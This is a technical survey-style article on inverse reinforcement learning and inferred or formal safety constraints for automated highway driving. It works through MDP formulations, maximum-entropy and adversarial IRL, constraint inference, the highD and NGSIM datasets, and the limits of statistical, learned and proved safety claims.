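# Inverse reinforcement learning with formal safety constraints for autonomous highway driving

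## Highway driving as a decision problem, and what a safety guarantee is

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the objective that recorded behaviour seems to serve. On highways, researchers use them to turn recordings of human drivers into a score for an automated car to maximise, so that the car follows and overtakes roughly as people do. Maximising this score does not rule out a collision, so researchers add formal safety constraints, which are mathematical conditions that every action of the car must meet. These conditions come from traffic rules and from the physics of braking and steering.

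Deciding whether to overtake a truck illustrates most of the problem. Suppose an automated car, which researchers call the ego car, is following a truck at 80 km/h. Another car is approaching in the lane to its left at 120 km/h, 60 metres behind. The ego car can stay where it is and lose time, or it can pull out. The other car gains 11 metres every second, so if the ego car pulls out and is slow to speed up, the driver behind has a little over five seconds to avoid hitting it.

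To hand this choice to a computer, researchers write it as a Markov decision process. The state lists what the decision may depend on, here the positions, speeds and lanes of the three vehicles. An action is what the ego car can do next: brake, hold its speed, accelerate, change lane. Transition probabilities describe which state is likely to follow, given the present state and the action. A reward attaches a number to each step, and a policy is the rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as a search for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, which in its basic form is

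$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one decision a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third of its face value.

A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. How well this holds on a road depends on how complete the state is. If the driver behind has been accelerating for four seconds and the state includes only her current speed, it omits the best clue to what she will do next.

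Specifying the reward is difficult. The open-source driving simulator highway-env uses one written by hand. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, which documents the simulator's main task, full speed adds 0.4 per step, driving in the rightmost lane adds 0.1, and a collision subtracts 1. Before the simulator rescales these values, a crash subtracts as much as two seconds of ideal driving add, and the car also loses whatever reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode. The reward has no term for keeping a safe distance. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that the designers left it out deliberately because they expect a car to learn to keep its distance from a leader that could brake at any time. This works to the extent that the simulated leaders do brake. The same page describes choosing a reward that produces realistic driving as a hard problem and leaves it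 open. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve this problem by estimating the reward from what human drivers did.

The learned part of the car's software usually sits between perception and low-level control. Perception turns camera and radar signals into positions and speeds, and low-level control turns a decision into throttle, brake and steering. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, study a typical case in which a neural network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and outputs three numbers, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The action with the largest number is selected, and other software converts it into an acceleration. Nothing in this arrangement corrects an error in perception, so if the measured gap is ten metres too long, a decision that would be safe at that gap may be unsafe at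 the true one.

Highways suit a formal treatment better than city streets do. All traffic on a carriageway travels in the same direction, lanes reduce most sideways motion to a few discrete choices, and nearly all road users are cars or trucks. Cars in a single lane cannot change order, so Prebet and colleagues could prove the cases of a car ahead and a car behind separately. But high speed makes mistakes more serious. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 69 metres from 120 km/h, excluding reaction time.

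### Recorded and simulated traffic

Researchers who want to learn from human highway driving often use one of two public recordings. The older is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), for which a US government programme filmed traffic from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), the Los Angeles part covers 640 metres of a five-lane freeway for 45 minutes of one June morning and gives every vehicle's position each tenth of a second. A second freeway site adds another 45 minutes. Much of the recorded traffic is congested. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) found no vehicle that averaged more than 75 km/h, on roads with a limit of 105. They also repeat earlier warnings that the raw tracks contain physically implausible accelerations and false collisions, and the false collisions are an especially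 serious error when the goal is to infer what drivers avoid.

Krajewski and colleagues recorded highD with a drone that hovered beside German highways near Cologne. The dataset covers 110,000 vehicles over 16.5 hours at six sites, and the vehicle detector's average position error is below 3 centimetres. Mean speeds cluster around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars, as in the scene above. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, so the data include no rain or night driving. The median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 seconds, which is often too short to see a driver wait behind a truck, decide to change lanes and do so. Of more than 11,000 lane changes, 5,600 are recorded from start to finish. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) reports that slow traffic is also scarce in highD. That project searched the recordings for scenes relevant to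 a UN regulation on automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h.

Recorded drivers cannot respond to a car that was not there, so simulators use drivers controlled by formulas. By default, the simulator highway-env places 50 other vehicles on four lanes, runs each episode for 40 seconds and lets the ego car decide once a second. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the formulas for the other cars. One speeds a car up towards its preferred speed and slows it as the gap ahead shrinks. Another permits a lane change only if the gain is large enough and the new follower need not brake too hard. These formulas do not model distraction, such as a driver looking at a phone. The cars move according to a kinematic bicycle model, described in the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, which includes geometry but not tyre forces, so it cannot simulate a tyre losing grip on a wet bend.

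SUMO is a traffic simulator for road networks of any size, and its drivers also follow programmed rules. The Technical University of Munich's *CommonRoad* page mentions it as a tool for populating maps with traffic. CommonRoad is a collection of motion-planning benchmarks. *CommonRoad* (Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, 2017) builds each benchmark from a vehicle model, a cost function and a scenario, and gives each one a unique ID so that other groups can repeat the experiment. The vehicle models range from a single point mass to a multi-body model, according to CommonRoad's *Vehicle Models and Cost Functions*. Some scenarios replay NGSIM traffic, in which the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the ego car does. CommonRoad's *Getting Started* notes that time moves in discrete steps. At 30 m/s a car covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so checking only at each step does not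 cover the motion in between.

### Four claims that share the word "safe"

Suppose a policy drives 1,000 of highway-env's 40-second episodes without a crash. The weakest safety claim one can make is that the policy had few or no collisions in these tests, which cover about eleven hours of driving among cars that follow two formulas. More hours may not help much. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, warn that the value of each test mile drops quickly when most of the miles come from the same quiet stretches of highway.

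A statistical bound with a stated confidence goes further because it also covers drives that have not happened yet. If the 1,000 episodes are independent samples of the traffic in question and none ends in a crash, then with 95% confidence the true probability of a crash is below about 3 in 1,000 per episode (the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$). At 40 seconds per episode, that limit is equivalent to one crash every 3.7 hours, so eleven hours without a crash do not rule out a very bad driver. By the same arithmetic, showing that there is less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation report for a much larger figure, tens of billions of miles, as the requirement for acceptable safety across all possible scenarios. The bound also applies only to the software that drove those miles, and they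 write that it is an open question whether each update requires testing again.

A limit on expected cost enters earlier, while the policy is still learning. Liu and colleagues add to the decision process a cost $c$, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a threshold $\epsilon$, and then admit only policies for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon,$$

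where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. The bound applies to an average over all drives. Leave discounting aside and set $\epsilon$ to 0.001, and a policy that crashes on one drive in a thousand passes. Put discounting back, at 0.99 per second, and a crash five minutes into the drive counts for a twentieth of a crash at the start. Liu and colleagues also describe a stricter form that charges almost the full cost to a drive if a single step in it looks unsafe, though the limit still falls on an average over drives.

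Setting $\epsilon$ to zero requires collisions to have probability zero, since costs are never negative and their average must then be zero. But a learning algorithm typically estimates this average from sampled drives, and an estimate of zero, like a clean test record, shows only that no collisions occurred in those drives.

Constraints can be soft or hard. A soft constraint is a penalty or an average limit, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a violation. In the scene behind the truck, a soft constraint penalizes cutting in front of the faster car, but the ego car still pulls out if the time saved is worth more than the penalty. A hard constraint forbids pulling out whenever the gap is too small, whatever the reward. Not all traffic rules fit neatly into one of these categories. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous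 driving*, give an example of a ranking that puts clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. They report no consensus on how far automated cars should follow such rankings.

The strongest of the four claims is a proof that covers every behaviour of a stated model. Prebet and colleagues prove that an ego car on a single straight lane never hits the car in front. In their model, the car in front may choose any acceleration within its physical limits and change it at any moment. The ego car reacts at least once every $T$ seconds and can always brake at some guaranteed rate. At each decision, its controller checks the gap and brakes if the check fails. The proof leaves all these quantities as symbols, so it holds for any values that meet the stated conditions. It assumes that a crash is still avoidable at the start.

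A safety guarantee proved on a model therefore depends on how well the model matches the system. Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch as soon as they turned to the highway-env agents that came with their case study. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller steers the car towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s, so the theorem, though true of the specification, did not apply to those agents. More generally, Zhao and colleagues write in their comparison of methods that formal methods can cover the whole space of scenarios within a suitable model, but that their models match reality less well than road tests or sampled simulations do.

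### How long a guarantee lasts

Each of these claims also has a horizon, the length of time for which it holds, and a finite horizon can mislead. A car travelling at 30 m/s with stationary traffic 140 metres ahead can pass a planner's three-second collision check by holding its speed. It covers 90 metres in that time, which leaves it 50 metres from the traffic, but it needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Mehdipour and colleagues use the established term "inevitable collision state" for a position like this, where the car will crash whatever it does next.

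Formal methods have a stricter standard. In the definition that Mehdipour and colleagues use, a safety specification has the form "for all times, an undesired outcome never happens". The outcome need not be a crash. "Stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, even though leaving the lane is often safe. No amount of driving without a violation can prove such a statement, though a single violation disproves it. Statistics cannot prove it either, because any constant crash rate above zero, however small, makes a crash almost certain over unlimited driving.

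A proof can guarantee safety over an unbounded horizon, meaning for a trip of any length. The usual method is to find an invariant set, a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the car forever, and to show that no permitted action leads out of it. The theorem of Prebet and colleagues has an unbounded horizon.

### What to learn and what to forbid

The safety constraints don't determine whether the ego car should pull out, since a car that stayed behind the truck for the whole trip could satisfy all of them. Traffic codes don't specify how big a gap drivers accept, how long they stay behind a truck, or when they slow down to let someone in, but these choices matter. The Federal Highway Administration notes that existing models of freeway merging tended to predict too much congestion because they left out cooperation between drivers, and its researchers used the NGSIM recordings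 to build a model that includes it.

Recordings of drivers are a poor source of rules about what a car must never do, though. Krajewski and colleagues found tailgating and risky lane changes in highD, so a method that copies its drivers faithfully will also copy some of that behaviour. When a manoeuvre is missing from 45,000 kilometres of driving, nobody can tell from its absence alone whether drivers consider it forbidden or had no occasion for it.

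Researchers in this field therefore learn an objective for good driving from demonstrations, and they use traffic rules and physics to set constraints that rule out what the car must never do. When the car is behind the truck, the constraints determine whether it may pull out. If it may, the learned objective weighs the time saved against making the driver behind brake.

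## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the objective behind drivers' actions in recorded highway traffic. Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to learn from such recordings, instead trains a network to output the driver's action in each recorded situation. An estimated objective can also score manoeuvres that nobody recorded, and if it is a short weighted sum, an engineer can read the weights. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fits such sums to individual drivers and gives readability as a main reason for doing so. IRL assumes that drivers choose, at least roughly, what their own objective ranks highest.

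### From feature matching to a likelihood

The terms of the weighted sum are features, which are numbers such as speed, acceleration or distance to the car ahead. If $f(s_t)$ is the list of features in state $s_t$ and $\theta$ the list of weights, the reward is $\theta \cdot f(s_t)$. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built their *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) on a simple consequence. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ equals $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

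$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} f(s_t)\right]$$

is the policy's vector of feature expectations. A policy with the same feature expectations as the driver therefore earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the true weights are.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for reward weights under which the driver outscores it by as much as possible. It then trains a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, adds that policy to the comparison and repeats until the driver's lead is negligible. They tested it on a simulated highway, where short demonstrations were enough to reproduce several driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible.

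Feature matching doesn't settle what the weights are. If all the weights are zero, for example, every policy is optimal, including the driver's. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose in 2008. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, they take the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. It has the form

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{-C(\zeta)}}{Z},\qquad C(\zeta)=\theta\cdot f_\zeta ,$$

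where $\zeta$ is a trajectory, $f_\zeta$ adds up its features, $C$ is its cost (the negative of its reward, so the weights change sign) and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. The model thus leaves room for drivers who usually, but not always, pick the best option.

Fitting the weights means making the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

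$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\theta\cdot f_\zeta-\log\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot f_{\zeta_i}}\Big],$$

where the inner sum runs over all the trajectories $\zeta_i$ that the driver could have chosen. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i P(\zeta_i)\,f_{\zeta_i}-f_\zeta\Big],$$

the features that the model expects minus the features in the recording. (With rewards in place of costs, the order is reversed.) If the model predicts more hard braking than drivers actually did, the update raises the cost of braking. The updates stop when prediction and recording agree, so the method ends up matching features again, now with a probability for every alternative.

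The inner sum is hard to compute because a car can follow infinitely many trajectories. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the cost by a quadratic function around each recorded trajectory, which turns the sum into an integral with a known solution. The approximation assumes that the driver's choice is close to a local optimum.

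Huang and colleagues replace the infinite set of possible trajectories with a short list. For a car travelling at speed $v$, they consider end speeds from $v-5$ to $v+5$ m/s in steps of 1 m/s, in the present lane and each neighbouring lane, which gives at most 33 candidates. A smooth polynomial curve connects the car's present motion to each target over five seconds. They simulate each candidate once, store its features and fit the weights from those. For one driver with 35 demonstrations, the process took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor.

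The list also limits what the model can represent. Its strongest slowdown is 5 m/s over five seconds, an average of 1 m/s², so it contains no emergency stops. It contains no abandoned lane changes either.

### Three options behind the truck

The ego car is again behind the truck and has three candidates: stay behind, move into a large gap in the left lane, or cut into a short one. In this example, every ten seconds of lost time adds 1 to the cost, a lane change adds 2, and a short gap adds another 3. The truck is about to leave the highway, so staying behind it loses only ten seconds. The costs are therefore 1, 2 and 5, and the probabilities are $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-5}$, each divided by their sum of 0.51. The table shows these probabilities and those for a second scene, in which the truck stays on the highway and the large gap opens only after 40 seconds.

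| Candidate | Time lost, truck leaving | Cost | Probability | Time lost, truck staying | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 10 s | 1 | 0.72 | 70 s | 7 | 0.09 |
| Large gap | 0 s | 2 | 0.27 | 40 s | 6 | 0.24 |
| Short gap | 0 s | 5 | 0.01 | 0 s | 5 | 0.67 |

Suppose that in the first scene the recorded driver took the large gap. The model's expected values were 0.72 units of lost time and 0.28 lane changes, but the driver lost no time and made one lane change. The gradient is therefore +0.72 for time and −0.72 for lane changes, so the update raises the penalty on delay and lowers the penalty on lane changes. The weight on short gaps also rises, but only in proportion to 0.01, because the model assigned little probability to a short gap.

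If a planner draws a candidate at random according to the probabilities, it cuts into the short gap about once in 76 such scenes. If it always takes the lowest-cost candidate, it never cuts into the short gap in the first scene but always does in the second. This is because the penalty of 3 for a short gap equals the cost of thirty seconds of waiting, and the wait for the large gap in the second scene is longer than that.

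Raising the penalty only increases the delay at which the planner prefers to cut into the short gap. With a penalty of 100, it prefers to cut in after about 17 minutes, a delay that hardly ever happens behind a truck. A hard constraint would rule out the short gap, so in the second scene the planner would wait 40 seconds for the large gap.

The demonstrations can't supply the right penalty for short gaps. If one driver in a hundred cuts in when the chance arises, the fitted model reproduces roughly that rate. If no driver does, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty goes to infinity. Researchers usually add a regularisation term that pulls all weights towards zero. The penalty then settles at a finite value, which depends on the strength of that term and the number of recordings as well as on the drivers' aversion to short gaps.

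Huang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with collisions. They set the collision weight to −10 by hand because this fitted the drivers' behavior better than a learned weight did. When the collision feature is at its full value, this weight makes a trajectory about 22,000 times less likely than the same trajectory without a collision, but it does not rule the trajectory out, so the constraint is still soft.

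### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Listing candidates works for a five-second plan with features chosen in advance. For longer behaviour, or when nobody knows which features matter, researchers often use adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, build on it. One neural network gives each state and action a score $f(s,a)$, and a second network is the policy $\pi$. The score defines a classifier,

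$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

which estimates the probability that a given step came from a human and not from the policy.

Training alternates between the two networks. Updating $f$ raises $D$ on human steps and lowers it on the policy's steps. Updating the policy with $f$ as its reward makes its driving harder to distinguish from the human's. When the classifier can do no better than chance, $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals the logarithm of the policy's action probability.

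The general form of adversarial IRL splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. The shaping term rewards the car for reaching certain states and penalizes it for leaving them. Over a long drive these rewards and penalties cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. If the current state and action determine the next state, training that converges recovers the reward up to a shaping term.

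A neural network is hard to interpret because no single weight stands for headway or comfort. Training also requires a simulator, so the formulas that control the simulated cars influence what the policy learns.

### How closely learned objectives reproduce highway driving

An early highway study, *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* by Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard (2015), used maximum-entropy IRL to learn the styles of individual drivers. It computed the single best trajectory under the current weights, rather than summing over alternatives, and compared its features with those of the driver's trajectory. Huang and colleagues object that a single optimum is too strong an assumption, because people drive imperfectly and often have several good options. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for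 Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) add that this study and a related one either ignored other road users or predicted them with very simple models, such as constant speed. This matters on a highway, where most decisions concern other cars.

Sun and colleagues modelled how merging drivers interact with cars on the main road. They took 134 merges from NGSIM's recordings of Interstate 80 in California and fitted the model to 80 of them. In the model, a merging driver first decides whether to go in front of a car on the main road or behind it, then chooses a trajectory. Each decision has its own weights, since a driver who goes behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. On 20 test trajectories, the predicted path was on average 0.62 metres from the real one, and 1.01 metres in the worst case.

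The results on the first decision are less clear. The overall error score was 0.205, compared with 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. But the component for the manoeuvre drivers actually made was about twice the network's (0.112 against 0.056). The lower overall score came from the two components that weigh errors about aggressive and dangerous manoeuvres.

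Huang and colleagues used 15 minutes of NGSIM traffic data from US Highway 101 and tested 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes. Their features cover speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and the total braking that the ego car forces on others. They measure closeness to the car in front as $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the headway in seconds. This is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two, so the penalty for following closely grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

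The error is the distance between the real position after five seconds and the closest position predicted by the three most probable candidates. Weights fitted to each driver separately gave a mean error of 2.07 metres, and one set of weights for all drivers gave 2.68. The standard formulas for car-following and lane changes gave 4.50, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99. Removing the term for braking by other drivers raised the error of the shared weights from 2.68 to 3.41 metres.

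These comparisons somewhat favour the learned objectives. The learned model is scored on the best of three trajectories, while the standard formulas produce only one. The simulation also replays the other cars' recorded motion unless the ego car gets in their way, and no planner on the road has that information in advance. When the team replaced the recorded motion with forecasts, the personal error rose to 2.32 metres and the shared error to 2.72 metres.

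The split between training and test data is another problem. The team cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second segments, which total 250 seconds and so must overlap heavily. Randomly assigning 35 segments to training and 15 to testing therefore puts much of the same driving in both sets. The shared weights came from only 20 vehicles and benefited less from this overlap on most drivers, so part of the advantage of personal weights may be an artefact.

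Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety, because a model that copies a tailgater exactly has an error of zero. The direction of an error also matters. An error of two metres along the lane may be harmless, while the same error sideways in a lane 3.66 metres wide can put the car across the line.

### Learning from people who crash

Kim and colleagues took their highway data from an earlier experiment in which 47 people played a driving game based on the simulator highway-env. Players had fuel for at most a minute and tried to overtake 35 other cars on a three-lane road. Of the 4,089 episodes, 72.4% ended in a collision, and players overtook every car in 16%.

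The scoring rule explains much of this. Players earn points at a rate proportional to the square of their speed, up to 144 per second, and lose 200 for a crash. At top speed, a player earns 200 points in 1.4 seconds. A crash also ends the episode, but nobody gets hurt. IRL can accurately recover this trade-off between speed and crashes, but the resulting objective would be dangerous in a real car.

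The crashes may also happen because players don't look far enough ahead. Kim and colleagues point out that standard IRL assumes people plan over the whole future, and that different pairs of reward and planning process can produce the same behaviour. A player who drives into a closing gap may not mind crashing, or may not have foreseen the crash. Kim and colleagues' method trains four policies on one shared reward, with explicit lookahead from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and another network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

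On episodes that the method had not seen, its most probable action matched the player's in 71.8% of steps, compared with 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. Always predicting "idle" (no change of speed or lane) would have scored higher than both, because players chose it about 79% of the time in those episodes. The average negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving little probability to what players did, is a fairer comparison. It fell from 4.42 with standard adversarial IRL to 1.51 with the method, though plain behaviour cloning reached 0.62.

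When the learned policy drove by itself in new traffic, it crashed in 83 to 84% of episodes, more often than the people it learned from. It did so even though training added a 50-point penalty for every collision to the learned reward. The crash rate depends partly on how far ahead a policy plans. With the same reward, the policy with the shortest lookahead crashed in 86 to 87% of episodes, and the one with the longest still crashed in 77 to 78%.

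Crash data can still be useful for safety because they show which gaps people misjudge and what the seconds before a collision look like. A method that labelled crashes as failures could learn to avoid those situations. Standard IRL has no such label, so it treats each step of a crashed episode as an example of what the driver wanted.

### What the recordings leave undetermined

Ordinary traffic recordings contain too few crashes because people on real roads mostly avoid them. At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 45,000 kilometres of driving in highD would contain about 0.0003 fatal crashes. Near-collisions are more common but still make up a small part of the dataset. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has many examples for estimating the weights for speed and comfort, but very few for the last second before an impact.

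IRL can best address this scarcity by also learning from what drivers did not do. Huang and colleagues simulate candidate trajectories that end in a crash, and the driver's choice of a different one counts as evidence against them, so no human has to crash. But the evidence depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which must predict whether the driver behind would have braked. When the team made the other cars keep to their recorded paths, the model fitted the training data better and the test data worse, probably, they write, because it treated manoeuvres as dangerous when real drivers would have made room for them. People also still have to choose the size of the crash penalty, which the team fixed at −10.

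A more basic difficulty is that even unlimited data could not single out one reward, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who always pulls out to pass trucks could be maximizing a reward for speed or a reward for being in the left lane. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour as long as the left lane is free. If a safety constraint closes that lane, a car maximizing the first reward keeps moving at the truck's speed, while a car maximizing the second could slow to a crawl, since its reward doesn't depend on speed.

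Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how a learner can carry an expert's behaviour over to a new environment or to additional constraints. Many existing methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, without ensuring that it carries over. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can make the resulting behaviour too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli average over a bounded set of fitting rewards, chosen so that no policy is favoured in advance in the original environment. They prove that planning with this average, the centroid, gives the policy that performs best on average across the set.

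For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model and visits every state, the centroid is, up to rescaling, the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action. In the first truck scene, the three candidates would get −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33, which are the original costs with the sign reversed and then 0.67 added to each. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid gives 1 to that action and 0 to the others. The algorithm for this case gives every action the same value in states missing from the data.

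This is a principled way to choose when nothing else is known, but it doesn't add information that the demonstrations lack. Any reward is consistent with the data in states the expert never visited, and a centroid that rates braking and accelerating equally doesn't help in an emergency. The method so far handles only problems with a finite table of states, and its tests used grids of ten by ten cells.

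Their sample bounds also depend on how rare events are. In the simplest case, the number of recordings needed to guarantee exact recovery of the centroid is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state the expert visits. With 1,000 states and 95% confidence, if only one recording in 10,000 reaches that state, the guarantee requires about 99,000 recordings, each at least 1,000 steps long.

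In practice, researchers narrow the choice of reward functions by allowing only a handful of sensible features, which exclude "being in the left lane". This works if the features are the right ones. Kim and colleagues found that the highway rewards from their method and from standard adversarial IRL correlated at 0.86, about as strongly as repeated runs of either method. This shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is the players' true reward, because the two methods share most of their assumptions.

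Drivers also differ. If half of them stay one second behind the car ahead and half stay three seconds behind, a single objective with one preferred headway may settle near two seconds, which no driver in the data keeps. Huang and colleagues reduced the error by using separate weights for each driver, though the reservation about overlapping segments applies to this result. But a minute of driving is little data for learning a person's style, and personal weights depended more on accurate forecasts of the other cars than shared weights did.

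An objective fitted to one driver also reproduces that driver's bad habits more accurately. Someone has to decide whose driving the car should copy, and excluding the worst tailgaters improves the average following distance but doesn't set a minimum. Researchers can also try to infer such limits from demonstrations, as constraints separate from the objective.

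## Inferring the constraints from demonstrations

Human drivers follow limits that no traffic code states as numbers. For example, they leave more room behind a truck and slow down when the road is crowded. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is designed to infer these limits from demonstrations, so that a car can obey them while pursuing a separate objective. For a car waiting to pass a truck, the limit would be the smallest gap in the next lane that drivers accept, however long they have to wait.

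### From a cost limit to a learned constraint

ICRL works with a constrained Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with limits on expected cost, like the limit on collisions described earlier. Each limit applies to an average over drives, so any limit above zero allows individual violations. A limit of zero rules them out, but only if costs can't be negative, because a negative cost can offset a violation. For example, if the cost is 20 minus the gap in metres, a step at a gap of 5 metres costs 15 and a step at 35 metres costs −15. A car that spends equal time at each gap has an average cost of zero, even though it tailgates half the time.

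In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a constraint hard if its limit equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which is usually zero. They illustrate ICRL with an agent that seeks the shortest path across a grid. Its first policy goes straight to the goal. The expert took a detour, so the algorithm forbids part of the direct path and trains a new policy. That policy finds another shortcut that the expert avoided, and the algorithm forbids it too. This repeats until the policy reproduces the detour.

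For costs that are weighted sums of features, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive a simple update. Apart from a tolerance term, it is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_i])\big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the cost weight of feature $f_i$, $\eta$ is a step size, and the two averages are over the policy's drives and the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same difference. But here the reward stays fixed and no weight can fall below zero, so learning can make a behaviour more expensive but never more attractive.

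In the second truck scene, where the truck stays on the highway, a policy based only on lost time and lane changes cuts into the short gap with probability 0.98. If no recorded driver cut in, the weight on short gaps rises. The probability falls to 0.67 at a weight of 3 and to 0.002 at a weight of 10. The updates shrink as the policy approaches the drivers' behaviour, so the weight keeps growing slowly and the short gap never becomes strictly forbidden.

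The update compares the drivers with a policy that maximises an assumed reward, so an error in the reward becomes an error in the constraint. For example, if the reward omits comfort, the policy brakes hard whenever this saves time. The drivers don't, so the algorithm learns a constraint that forbids hard braking. A car that obeyed this constraint would not brake hard in an emergency. Most ICRL methods assume that the reward is known, which is true in a simulator but not for human drivers.

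Even with the right reward, many constraints fit the same data. A constraint that forbids everything the drivers did not do always fits, so most methods add a term that favours the least restrictive explanation. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on seven-by-seven grids where they knew which cells were forbidden. Most methods learned a policy close to the expert's, but the constraints they recovered were usually larger than the true ones. A policy that matches the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the inferred constraints are correct.

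### The highD benchmark

Liu and colleagues also built the highway test that later work has used most. They cut the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios, picked one car in each as the ego car and had the others follow their recorded paths. The ego car receives 76 numbers about its surroundings and must reach the end of the road segment. One version limits its speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and another requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

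The demonstrations don't come from the recorded drivers. Nobody knows what limits those drivers observed, so nobody could check whether a method had recovered them. Liu and colleagues instead trained an agent that knew the true limit, recorded its drives and discarded those that broke the limit. They then gave the remaining drives to four methods:

- GACL trains a classifier to separate the expert's steps from the policy's and subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps that look unlike the expert's.
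- BC2L uses a similar classifier but treats its output as a cost with a limit.
- MECL fits a single constraint by maximum entropy.
- VICRL, their own method, fits a probability distribution over constraints.

The table gives the share of test drives that broke the true limit, and the average reward that the car collected without breaking it.

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
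|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL has the fewest violations mainly because it drives badly, with its car leaving the road far more often than the others. VICRL offers the best compromise, but its car still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of drives and the distance limit in almost a third. The standard deviations are between 9 and 17 percentage points, so some differences between methods are small by comparison. Liu and colleagues also report that the methods could not prevent collisions, especially in the task with the distance limit.

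These results come from favourable conditions, since the demonstrations contained no violations. In a simulated robot task, Liu and colleagues added random actions to the expert's behaviour so that 20, 50 or 80% of the demonstrations broke the limit. The learned policies then committed significantly more violations, and GACL and BC2L were affected most. Real highway recordings include tailgating, so they are closer to the demonstrations with violations.

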